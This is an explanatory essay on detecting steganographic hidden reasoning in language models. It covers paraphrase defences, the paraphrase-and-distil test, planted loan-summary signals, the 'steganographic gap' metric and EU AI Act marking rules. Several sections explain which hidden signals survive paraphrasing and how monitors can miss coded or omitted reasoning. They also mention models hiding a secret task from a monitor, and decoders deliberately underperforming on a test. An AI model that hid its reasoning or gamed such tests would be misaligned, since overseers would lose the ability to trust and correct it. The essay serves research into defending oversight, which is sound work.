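Paraphrased reasoning is usually judged by answer accuracy. If P₁ is the share of correct answers with the original reasoning and P₂ the share with the paraphrase, the defence reduces accuracy by P₁ − P₂. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-4's preferences instead. On mathematical questions, they scored only how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, because a paraphraser can easily copy it.

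A model may still reach the right answer after paraphrasing changes the meaning of its reasoning, so measuring accuracy doesn't catch every change that matters. A person monitoring the altered reasoning would get a false picture of what the model was doing.

### The first results

Roger and Greenblatt introduced the defence and this way of scoring it. In their demonstration with political questions, the coded opening sentences raised the share of answers that matched the user's views from 54% to 80%. They then tested the defence on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematical questions. Their hiding schemes were programs that could call language models as often as needed, and they expected these schemes to be stronger than any that a model of the time could learn.

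In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the text with the hidden message and GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased it. The paraphraser was deliberately the weaker model, because one that can read a hidden message may also keep it in the paraphrase.

Some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably harming its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters). Among the main schemes, only those that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit after paraphrasing. A variant designed to look less suspicious still carried 2 bits on average, with a small loss of quality.

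Three bits can distinguish only eight options, which is far too little for a long hidden argument, and Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this limit makes hidden reasoning mostly useless. But one bit is enough for a yes or no, and at three bits per 1,000 characters, a chain of thought of 10,000 characters could carry 30 bits. Whether a few surviving bits are harmless therefore depends on what the hidden message has to contain.

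Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's quality scores by 8% on the general instructions. On the mathematical questions, it preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 when the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it. GPT-3.5 did worse when it wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser was using GPT-4's reasoning and not just solving the problem again.

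A weak paraphraser may detect that a model's choice of a large prime number could hold a message but be unable to generate another suitable prime. In code, it may be unable to determine whether it can safely swap two function calls whose order might carry a signal. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as a concept illustrated with an unusual example instead of a standard one. They also expect paraphrasing to hurt performance on tasks where exact wording matters, such as poetry.

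### The paraphrase-and-distil test

A developer could also use paraphrase to test whether a model relies on hidden signals, by replacing each paragraph of reasoning with a paraphrase before the model continues and checking whether accuracy falls. But accuracy could also fall because the unfamiliar text distracts the model. In an exploratory experiment for *Do Reasoning Models Use Their Scratchpad Like We Do?* (Roger, 2025), a post from Anthropic, asking a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

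The post's main test avoids this by training new models on the paraphrases. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation. The test has four steps:

1. **Collect reasoning.** Roger took 10,000 chains of thought with correct answers to mathematical problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model had already gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and might therefore have taught it a code.
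2. **Paraphrase it.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each chain in a standard format, with some randomness in its choice of words. Roger discarded the roughly 10% of pairs in which the length changed by more than a quarter.
3. **Distil it.** He trained two copies of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. One copy learned from the original chains and the other from the paraphrases.
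4. **Compare the copies.** Both answered questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, writing their own reasoning as they went.

The copy trained on paraphrases scored almost the same as the other copy. It should have done worse if the original wording had helped Claude reach its answers.

Several controls suggest that the readable reasoning accounted for the model's accuracy. A copy trained to answer without reasoning did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so extra text alone wasn't enough. With weaker base models, accuracy was much lower overall but again differed little between original and paraphrased reasoning. Randomly deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, in both the originals and the paraphrases. This test was less informative because the drop could just mean that base models struggle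 to learn from damaged text.

A reply in the discussion below the post turns the result into a rough bound. Let g be the difference in accuracy between the copies and s the share of the hidden signal that paraphrasing destroys. If accuracy falls in proportion to the signal lost, the hidden signal contributes at most

g / s.

The reply assumes that s is at least 20% and arrives at an upper bound of about 7 percentage points, which implies a g of about 1.4. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by over 50 points, so even at this bound most of the benefit would come from the visible text. But the 20% is based on how much the paraphrases standardised the text. If the paraphraser left the signal intact, s would be zero and there would be no bound. The reply also concedes that accuracy might not fall in proportion, since a small amount of visible reasoning could account for most of the benefit.

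The published examples also show changes of meaning that the test can't detect. In one, the model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong." It also gives the sine of 30° as "about" one half, when it is exactly one half. Neither error necessarily affects the final answer, but the first could badly mislead someone monitoring the reasoning for signs that a model knowingly submitted wrong answers.

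### Use in system cards

Anthropic repeated the test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on how it tested the model before release. It used 11,000 mathematical transcripts and compared the two copies on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. The paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had a new prompt that made it copy long stretches less often than Roger's prompt did. The two copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concludes that people can likely understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on mathematical tasks.

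The tested version was not the final one, but it had been through most of its reinforcement learning. This is a fairly small weakness, since Anthropic expects any hidden code to emerge gradually. Testing only on mathematics is a larger weakness, because a model gains little by hiding how it solves an equation.

In another experiment in the same system card, researchers instructed models to complete a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one while a weaker model monitored their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 may have referred to the task in less suspicious terms or left it out. Paraphrasing mathematical reasoning can't show which explanation is right, and no paraphrasing can reveal reasoning that a model didn't write down.

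Anthropic has since repeated the test. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, copies of the model trained on original reasoning and copies trained on paraphrased reasoning both solved about 86.4% of math problems. In the same month, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported any test for hidden reasoning.

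### Six planted signals

The paraphrase-and-distil test assumes that the paraphraser destroys the signal. Anwar and colleagues checked this assumption by planting signals themselves.

Their texts were summaries of loan applications. In the data, the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, completely determined whether the application succeeded, while income and expenses predicted the outcome only about 70% of the time. The researchers removed summaries that openly revealed the nationality, so a reader could do much better than 70% only by picking up a hidden signal.

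They planted six signals, one at a time: two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. For each signal, they trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both to write summaries that carried it and to decide applications from such summaries. The trained decoders got every decision right when the summaries had not been paraphrased.

The untrained version of the same model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per signal using each of two prompts. In the mild prompt, adapted from Roger's, the researchers emphasised keeping the structure and every detail. In the aggressive prompt, they warned of hidden messages and asked for new wording, sentence structure and formatting with the same meaning. To check the content, they gave an LLM judge 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases for each signal and prompt.

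| Planted signal | Correct decisions after mild paraphrase | Correct decisions after aggressive paraphrase | Content kept, mild | Content kept, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Formatting: lists | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Wording: choice of word | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Wording: grammatical voice | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Meaning: topics covered | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
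| Meaning: slant on the facts | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| All six | | | 97% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the mild paraphraser disabled only one signal and left the other five readable with 84–100% accuracy. Three of those five were in the formatting or wording, and each depended on a single feature. The mild paraphraser often rearranged existing phrases, and only 27–54% of the adjacent word pairs in its output were new. With the aggressive prompt, 68–84% were new, and the formatting and wording signals became much harder to read. The signals in the meaning survived both prompts almost intact.

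Each summary hid one bit, the applicant's nationality. With n = 1, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives 0.37 surviving bits at 84% accuracy and 0.04 bits at 61%, if errors are equally common in both directions. Their result of under 2 bits per answer leaves enough room for the whole signal to survive in every summary, so a low bit count is a poor measure of safety when a single bit settles the decision.

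Some information from the word-choice signal also survived paraphrasing. Its decoder was right 38% of the time, so someone who reversed all its decisions would be right 62% of the time. More generally, the decoders had learned from unparaphrased summaries, whereas one copy in the paraphrase-and-distil test learns from the paraphrases and could pick up a signal in its new form. For example, if a paraphraser always swapped numbered and bulleted lists, an old decoder would get every decision wrong, but a new one could learn the reversed pattern. The discussion below Roger's post raises this problem, and he tried to reduce it by standardising the text and sampling the wording at random.

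### Errors in the aggressive paraphrases

The aggressive prompt explicitly required every fact to survive. Anwar and colleagues nevertheless published examples of damaged summaries with errors such as these:

| Original summary | Aggressive paraphrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of 18,742 USD | Expenses become twelve times as large |
| 12 years in the current role | "A decade and a half" | The applicant gains three years of experience |
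| Full-time employment | A permanent position | A statement about hours becomes one about the type of contract |
| Expenses of $91,353, income of $80,929 and a loan of $28,983 | Expenses exceed earnings, and the loan is a considerable share of earnings | All three amounts are missing |
| 16 years as a full-time warehouse supervisor | The section breaks off after "The applicant" | The employment history is missing |

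The first of these is the mistake in rewrite B of the loan sentence. The damaged summary also kept the statement that the applicant's yearly earnings exceeded costs by $9,658. Since those earnings were $28,400, a careful reader could work out that $18,742 was an annual figure. Another paraphrase gave the applicant nine years in the job in one place and a decade in another.

The content scores are rough, partly because LLM judges can be unreliable and this one was the same model that wrote the paraphrases. The judge also seems to have been too strict at times. One of the published "degraded" examples keeps all the amounts but spells them out in words, so $25,445 becomes "twenty-five thousand four hundred forty-five dollars", and its only real addition is that the applicant's employment was continuous. The true share of faithful paraphrases could therefore be higher than 84%, but the judge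 may also have missed errors because it shares the paraphraser's weaknesses.

To test whether the damage mattered, the researchers used 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal and a model trained only on such summaries, so any change in its decisions had to come from the paraphrasing.

| Version of the summaries | All decisions correct | Correct among applications to accept | Correct among applications to reject |
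|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points under the aggressive prompt, but the model shifted towards acceptance. It wrongly accepted about 80 more of every 1,000 applications that the data marked for rejection. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the vague language and missing details, which removed warnings such as high expenses or a negative cash flow. That explanation fits the examples, although the wrong monthly figure would push the model towards rejection.

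The two paraphrasers differed by 1 point in overall accuracy but by 13 points in how often the judge rated the content as preserved. A developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Signals carried by the meaning

No improvement to the paraphraser would solve the problem with the last two signals. Let M(x) be the meaning of text x, and suppose that the hidden signal s depends only on that meaning, so that s = g(M(x)) for some rule g. A perfect paraphraser T leaves the meaning unchanged, so M(T(x)) = M(x), and therefore

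g(M(T(x))) = g(M(x)) = s.

Anyone who knows the rule can read the signal from the paraphrase as well as from the original. The defence is supposed to remove the signal and preserve the meaning, but here it cannot do both.

How often this happens depends on what the defence requires a paraphrase to preserve. If it requires only the same truth conditions, the paraphraser may replace a sceptical tone with a neutral one, as in turning rewrite E back into the original loan sentence. This would remove a signal that depended on tone alone, but not one that depended on which facts a summary included.

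Requiring only that a paraphrase serve the same use gives the paraphraser more freedom. One of Roger and Greenblatt's versions kept only information relevant to the question, so it could remove a signal by dropping irrelevant content. In the loan experiment, a paraphraser that reduced every summary to income, expenses and the amount requested would probably have removed both signals carried by the meaning. But someone must decide in advance which facts matter. If length of employment also bears on whether an applicant will repay, the defence discards part of the reasoning it was supposed to preserve.

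Replacing content may remove the signal without making the reasoning worse if the model could have used other content equally well, such as a different example of the same idea. The result is no longer strictly a paraphrase, and the paraphraser must be able to find a good replacement, which was the difficulty with the prime number.

A commenter on Roger's post finds signals in the meaning more worrying than signals in the wording, because paraphrasing would not remove them. The commenter guesses that current models use very little of either. The distillation result offers some support for the guess about wording but has no bearing on the guess about meaning.

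### Two readings of every result

Anwar and colleagues argue that the paraphrase-and-distil test is ambiguous whatever its result. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden signal, or the signal may have survived paraphrasing and both copies may have learned it. It is also possible that neither copy saw enough examples to learn the signal, so removing it made no difference.

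If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have carried useful hidden information. But the paraphraser may also have damaged the reasoning, as the aggressive one did with the loan summaries, or the paraphrases may be harder to imitate for some unrelated reason, such as an unusual style. Roger warned of most of these problems and chose common formatting to make the last one less likely.

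Anwar and colleagues say that a result of no difference would be uninterpretable if the paraphraser failed to remove the signal. Since nobody knows beforehand whether it failed, such a result is better described as evidence of uncertain strength. Suppose that there is a probability h that the model relies on a hidden signal and a probability b that the paraphraser would destroy it, and ignore the other complications. After a result of no difference, the probability that the model relies on such a signal is

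h(1 − b) / (h(1 − b) + 1 − h).

If h starts at 10%, a paraphraser that destroys one signal in six lowers it to 8.5%, and one that destroys two in three lowers it to 3.6%. The difference shows how much the conclusion depends on b, which neither Roger's post nor the Opus 4.6 system card measures. Neither figure is an estimate for Claude, because the six planted signals aren't a representative sample of what a model might learn.

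The mild paraphraser's poor results don't apply directly to Anthropic's tests either, because Anwar and colleagues adapted Roger's prompt to a much smaller model and a different kind of text. Anthropic's later test also used a prompt that led to less copying of the original. But the equal scores make it unlikely that Anthropic's paraphrasers did much damage to the reasoning that produces correct answers. The main doubt about the results published so far is whether a hidden signal would have survived the paraphrasing.

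Before using the paraphraser in the test, a developer could reduce that doubt by planting known signals in mathematical reasoning and measuring how many it removes. To interpret a difference between the copies, the developer could also run the procedure on reasoning from a model that had no opportunity to learn a code. Any loss of accuracy there would provide an estimate of the damage from paraphrasing alone, much as the 2,000 ordinary loan summaries did. Neither control would help with a signal in the meaning that nobody thought to plant.

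Anwar and colleagues show that paraphrasing can fail, but their experiment doesn't establish that it usually does. They caution that they taught the signals through explicit examples, and that a code a model develops during reinforcement learning may be less regular and easier to disrupt. They also note that current models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, but do so less well as the text becomes longer or more complex.

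Loan summaries also give a writer unusual freedom to choose what to mention and how to present it. Mathematical reasoning offers fewer such choices, though even the order in which a model tries different methods could carry information. However, a real code could be harder to remove than any of the six tested if it combined formatting, wording and meaning, or used a kind of signal that the experiment didn't include.

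Their alternative is to measure who can use the text, using the steganographic gap. The gap was positive for all six signals before paraphrasing, and it stayed at 0.30 or above for both signals in the meaning after the aggressive rewrite. This method requires someone to choose a task on which the hidden information would make a difference. The paraphrase-and-distil test also needs such a task, but it always uses the one the model was reasoning about. If a code helped a model coordinate with other copies of itself but did nothing for its mathematics, it would not change the scores of either distilled copy.

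## Detecting hidden signals by who can use the text

The steganographic gap departs from an older theory that compares texts instead of readers. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every message between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he suspects a code. The prisoners are safe as long as he can't tell their messages from ordinary letters.

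### Departures from innocent text

Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent texts and P₁ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. By Christian Cachin's definition, which Anwar and colleagues restate, a hiding scheme is ε-secure if

D(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ ε,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can help the warden. Otherwise, if half the texts he receives are innocent, the best possible test is right a share (1 + TV)/2 of the time. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of texts. With a TV of 0.1, the warden is right 55% of the time.

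Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, also limited the warden's computing power. Their warden first draws as many innocent messages as he has time for. He then draws from a source that supplies either more innocent messages or messages with hidden content, and guesses which. The scheme is secure if no warden with limited time is much more likely to answer "hidden" when the content is there than when it isn't. They proved that such schemes exist for any form of communication with enough variety, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography makes the same assumption.

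Both definitions need a supply of innocent text. Hopper and colleagues noted that nobody has fully described the distribution of many ordinary kinds of communication, for example when the source is a person. Collecting innocent examples of a model's reasoning is also circular, because a safety team would first have to know which chains of thought contain no hidden signal, which is what it wants to find out. Ordinary reasoning also varies so much between models and training methods that a sample from one model may not be representative of another.

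Some researchers instead ask an LLM judge whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. The judge can miss a good code, since good codes look ordinary, and can flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce some oddly worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is a code or a harmless by-product.

### Synonyms, and who had to preserve the meaning

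In older work on hiding data in text, the sender had to preserve the text's meaning. *A Survey On Semantic Steganography Systems* (2022) found that most of the systems it covered used a table of synonyms shared by sender and receiver, and the choice of synonym carried the message. The sender started from an existing text, so a poor substitution could change its meaning or draw the warden's attention.

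Most checks on meaning applied only to single words. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), some systems took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense. Others tested whether a candidate word commonly appears next to the neighbouring words, and later ones used a language model such as BERT to propose words that fit the context but need not be synonyms. Some systems also kept word frequencies unchanged to evade statistical detection, which is a separate requirement from preserving meaning.

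*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) distinguishes these edits from methods that generate new text around the message. Generated text has no original meaning to preserve, and the paper's human evaluation tested whether the text fooled readers. A chain of thought is also generated text, so the defender who paraphrases it is now the one who must preserve meaning. Wartime postal censors did not have to, and according to Hopper and colleagues, they sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random to stop hidden messages.

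### Usable information and the gap

Anwar and colleagues don't need a sample of innocent text, because they measure what readers can do with the suspect text. A text can contain information that a particular reader can't use. For example, encrypting a letter removes no information in the mathematical sense, but someone without the key can no longer act on it.

The steganographic gap builds on the value of a text for a task, the gain in expected score that I(Z) measured for the loan officer, and compares it for two families of readers. Decoders can read the hidden signal, if there is one. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. As before, Y is the right answer, X is what a reader already knows, Z is the text and U is the expected score of the best reader in the family:

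I_dec = U_dec(Y | X, Z) − U_dec(Y | X),

I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X),

Δ = I_dec − I_sen.

A positive Δ means that the text helps the decoder more. Dividing by the decoder's gain gives the normalised gap,

Δ / I_dec = 1 − I_sen / I_dec.

The measure is 0 when the decoder and the sentinel benefit equally from the text, and 1 when the sentinel gains nothing. In between, it is the share of the text's usefulness that only the decoder can access. When a model reasons, it writes for itself, so the same model serves as the decoder.

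Processing a text can increase its usable information, unlike information in the ordinary mathematical sense. Translating a French text into English adds no facts, but it makes the text useful to someone who reads only English. A paraphraser can therefore close the gap between the decoder and the sentinel either by damaging the signal for the decoder or by making it readable to the sentinel.

The classical theory is a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a text hides a message, half of the texts do, and the decoder is always right. The decoder's gain over guessing is then 1/2 and the best sentinel's is TV/2, so the normalised gap is 1 − TV. A perfectly secure scheme has TV = 0 and therefore a gap of 1. But scoring this task requires texts already labelled by whether they hide a message, so the formalism is more useful for tasks whose answers someone can check independently.

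### A coin-flip example

Anwar and colleagues trained small language models to work out the state of a coin after a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words. A second used one code word for heads and one for tails, and a third used the same code words plus one more for each side. The models then answered questions using one another's reasoning.

The third model's reasoning added 0.52 to its own accuracy and 0.37 to that of the second model, which knew half of the code words. The normalised gap was

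1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29.

The gap was 0.92 for the plain-speaking model, which knew none of the code words, and 0.70 when that model read the second model's reasoning. The number of unfamiliar code words doesn't predict the size of the gap, because exactly two were unfamiliar to the reader both when the gap was 0.29 and when it was 0.70.

A gain of 0.52 is slightly above the definition's maximum of 0.50, because the best reader can get at least half the answers right without the text by guessing. The model must have done a little worse than chance without the text. The error is small, but it shows that the experiments measure particular models under particular prompts, while the formula refers to the best reader in a family.

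### Tests with known signals

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) note in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Tests of the gap therefore rely on signals that researchers planted.

In the simplest test, Anwar and colleagues enciphered randomly chosen words in a model's reasoning. The sentinel got the enciphered text, and the decoder got the plain text, as if it had the key. The gap grew steadily with the share of enciphered words, but by different amounts on different tasks. With half the words enciphered, the normalised gap in their figures was 0.20 for coin flips, 0.41 for school mathematics and 0.55 for a set of harder questions in mathematics, science and business.

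Those texts spelled out every number in words. In a follow-up, the researchers left numerals readable and enciphered all the words. On school mathematics, the reasoning raised the sentinel's accuracy by 57.7 points and the decoder's by 58.4, a normalised gap of about 0.01, so the cipher hid almost nothing useful for answering the questions. The researchers had also inserted remarks into about half of the reasoning texts indicating that the model knew it was being evaluated. At detecting these remarks, the decoder was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, which is chance, giving a gap of 0.99.

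In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones, without mentioning nationality. After reading the summaries, the trained model and its untrained counterpart both made about 88% of the loan decisions correctly. The summaries contained no hidden information relevant to the decision, since any reader can recognise a negative tone.

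The two models did equally well with the summary, but the reported gap for this task was −1.00 because they started from different accuracies. The summary added 0.11 to the trained model's accuracy, so that model must have been right about 77% of the time without it. A gap of −1.00 implies that the untrained model gained 0.22, from about 66%. When the task was to guess the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything from the summary. An open signal may still become private with more training. Anwar and colleagues point out that in the earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, which they adapted, a model also began with tone but moved to a private code after much more training.

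They also used the gap to train a paraphraser for the coin-flip reasoning. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it whenever the decoder lost a correct answer. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The decoder's gain stayed at 0.51 while the sentinel's rose from 0.04 to 0.48, so the paraphraser had made the code readable to the sentinel instead of destroying it. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the decoder's answers left the gap at 0.91.

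This is better than the usual goal of a paraphrase defence, because the monitor can read what was hidden. But the paraphraser's instructions warned it about code words, and its training required a decoder with checkable answers. The reward also depended only on the final answer, so mistakes elsewhere in the reasoning would not have lowered it.

### The gap before and after paraphrasing

For the six signals planted in loan summaries, Anwar and colleagues calculate the gap as the decoder's accuracy minus that of a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries. The applicants' finances alone are enough for about 70% accuracy, so a signal that gives the decoder the right answer in every case should produce a gap of about 0.30.

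| Planted signal | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Formatting: lists | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Wording: choice of word | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Wording: grammatical voice | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Meaning: topics covered | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Meaning: slant on the facts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The gap for the slant on the facts moved from 0.28 to 0.30, which is within the margin of error. A negative gap means that the decoder, which had the code, was right less often than the sentinel, which did not. After the aggressive paraphrase, the decoder for the word-choice signal was right 38% of the time, while the sentinel stayed at about 70%. The decoder relied on a word that the paraphraser had changed, whereas the sentinel still based its answers on income and expenses.

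A negative gap is therefore good evidence that this decoder can no longer use the signal, but it doesn't measure how much of the signal is left. The best reader in the decoder's family could ignore the code and judge the finances as the sentinel does, which would bring the gap back to about zero.

A weak sentinel can make the gap negative for a different reason. On school mathematics, plain reasoning with no cipher raised a small model's accuracy by 78 points and a larger model's by 59, a gap of −0.19. The small model had more room to improve because it solved only 15% of the problems unaided, compared with 32% for the larger one.

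### Serving the same readers equally

A similarity measure compares two texts, whereas the gap compares two readers of one text. A defender who paraphrases reasoning can make both comparisons with the same quantities, by requiring that

I_sen(T(x)) ≥ I_sen(x) − δ and Δ(T(x)) ≤ η,

for small tolerances δ and η. The first condition keeps the paraphrase about as useful to an honest reader as the original. The second leaves a decoder with little extra. Neither uses a similarity score. The question of whether two texts mean the same has become whether they serve the same readers equally well for this task, which is sameness of use with the readers named.

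This test has an advantage for signals carried by the meaning, which a perfect paraphraser cannot remove. In one of the planted signals, some summaries included risk categories that had never been part of the application. Deleting them would change the meaning by most standards but wouldn't remove any information the sentinel needed, so the deletion could satisfy both conditions. Similarly, a reader without the key might say that the trained paraphraser changed the text's meaning and a reader with the key might disagree, but the test doesn't depend on who is right.

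The new question is also more lenient. The sentinel's accuracy on the planted summaries varied by at most 2.7 points across the original and paraphrased versions, even though an LLM judge found damaged content in about one in six of the aggressive paraphrases. Accuracy counts wrongly accepting an applicant and wrongly rejecting one as equal errors, so it largely hid the shift towards acceptance. A bank that loses more on a bad loan than on a missed good one could weight the errors accordingly and would then notice the shift. Evaluators still have to use judgment, but to choose the task and the costs of error rather than a similarity threshold. That seems an improvement, because a bank can estimate what a bad loan costs but has no comparable way to decide whether a cosine of 0.8 is high enough.

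### Tasks nobody chose, and effects that come later

The gap is zero for any hidden content that doesn't affect the chosen task. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a watermark. A watermark that identifies the provider doesn't help anyone decide whether to approve a loan, so the gap on loan decisions is zero however strong the watermark is. If the task were to identify the provider, the holder of the key would do much better than other readers, so the gap would be large. A single hidden bit is hard to detect in the classical theory, but it produces a large gap if it determines every loan decision.

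They prove that no finite list of tasks is enough, because someone can always construct a hidden message that leaves the gap at zero on every listed task but positive on another. Adding tasks can reduce the number of messages that escape detection, but not to zero. They recommend choosing tasks based on specific threats, which is sensible but covers only threats someone has thought of.

A second proof shows that the test can miss a hidden message that is useful only in combination with a fact the decoder learns elsewhere. The gap is zero if the test leaves that fact out and becomes positive once the fact is available. This is a practical problem for AI agents that browse the web, because a tester can't reproduce everything they will come across. The test would also miss a model that acts on a hidden instruction only after the test has ended.

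### Finding a matched reader

A gap is evidence of a hidden signal only if the sentinel, given the code, could use the text as well as the decoder. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, show that this is hard to arrange. They gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages and the same encoding rule. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. If neither model could guess a message without the text, a test with Gemini as the decoder and Claude as the sentinel would give a normalised gap of 0.99, although both had the rule.

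The gap between Gemini's and Claude's recoveries can't by itself show whether Claude was the weaker reader or just didn't know how the messages were encoded. The rule didn't fully specify how the message would appear in the text, and Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts, so it may have been reading its own convention. On a separate set of 72 Gemini texts, explaining how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's recoveries from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Claude had therefore failed mostly because it didn't know the convention, while the reason for GPT's failures is less clear.

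Refusal can also look like inability. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher about programming tasks with a secret input, then asked other models to find that input. In the run with the most training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 is newer, but it often returned empty answers to enciphered text, perhaps because of its safety training. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence. A decoder that recognises the test could also fail on purpose, which would make the gap look smaller.

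A correct answer also doesn't prove that the decoder read exactly what the text contained. Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, accepting only edits that a language model rated at least 7 out of 10 for preserving the visible meaning. Gemini still returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and returned the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text but correcting what looked like errors. A paraphrase that damages a small part of a hidden message may therefore leave the message usable.

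Differences in writing style can inflate the gap even when the two readers are the same kind of model. The gap for the heading signal started at 0.52, well above the expected 0.30, because its sentinel was right only 48% of the time. That sentinel had trained on short bulleted summaries, while the marked ones were long and cautious. It tended to accept every applicant. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduces the gap to about 0.35. If the same correction applied after the aggressive paraphrase, the remaining gap of 0.13 would disappear.

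Rewriting did not help with the topics signal, whose gap stayed near 0.5. The invented risk categories misled the sentinel, and only the decoder had the information needed to ignore them. The gap therefore combines the effect of information hidden from the sentinel with the harm done by the text's visible, misleading content.

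## Legal exemptions for edits that leave the meaning unchanged

The EU's AI Act lets a company leave AI-edited text unmarked if the edit was light enough. The company must decide whether the edit changed the text, but the Act doesn't specify which readers or what task to judge this by, as a safety team must when it measures the steganographic gap.

### The wording of Article 50(2)

Locize, a company that sells translation software, quotes the relevant clause in *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026). The clause lifts the marking duty "to the extent" that one of two things is true: the system assists with standard editing, or it makes no substantial change to the input data "or the semantics thereof" (its meaning). Another exception covers systems that a law authorises for fighting crime, whether or not they change the meaning.

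The words "to the extent" make the exemption depend on what a system does on a given occasion. If a chatbot writes a poem and then corrects a letter, the poem must be marked but the letter doesn't have to be.

The phrase about semantics is harder to interpret. Let A mean that the system substantially altered the input data, and M that it substantially altered the meaning. On the most natural reading, a system that doesn't alter "the data or the semantics" alters neither, so an edit is exempt if

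not A and not M.

A looser reading would exempt an edit that spares at least one of them:

not A or not M.

Two rewrites of the loan sentence show the difference. Rewrite B replaced "annual" with "monthly", and rewrite D translated the sentence into French.

| Rewrite | Words | Meaning | If both must survive | If one is enough | If only meaning counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, "monthly" | One of ten changed | Changed | Mark | Exempt | Mark |
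| D, French | Nearly all changed | Kept | Mark | Exempt | Exempt |

The looser reading is hard to defend because it would exempt almost any falsehood that can be introduced by changing one word. The European Commission's guidelines support the stricter reading, because they treat an alteration as substantial if the system significantly manipulated the data or its meaning. But they also exempt translation, which replaces practically every word. That exemption fits the last column better, where a change of wording matters only if it changes what the text conveys.

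The exception for unaltered input refers to input data "provided by the deployer", and the Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional activity. Taken literally, this exception covers a bank clerk's email to a customer but not her letter to a friend. The exception for standard editing has no such limit, so spelling corrections to the letter would still qualify. Regulators seem unlikely to insist on the literal reading, under which private letters would face stricter rules than business ones.

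### Who has to comply, and from when

The marking duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. The person who asks for an edit doesn't have to mark anything. According to the European Commission, providers that sign the voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply. Other providers must show this by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information.

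The guidelines don't specify what evidence would prove that an edit was light. A regulator who finds an unmarked text will often have only the output, but the exception depends on the input too. The provider could keep both, but the guidelines require providers to respect data protection law and to delete personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. A provider that wants proof of every exempt edit may therefore have to store more of its users' writing than it should.

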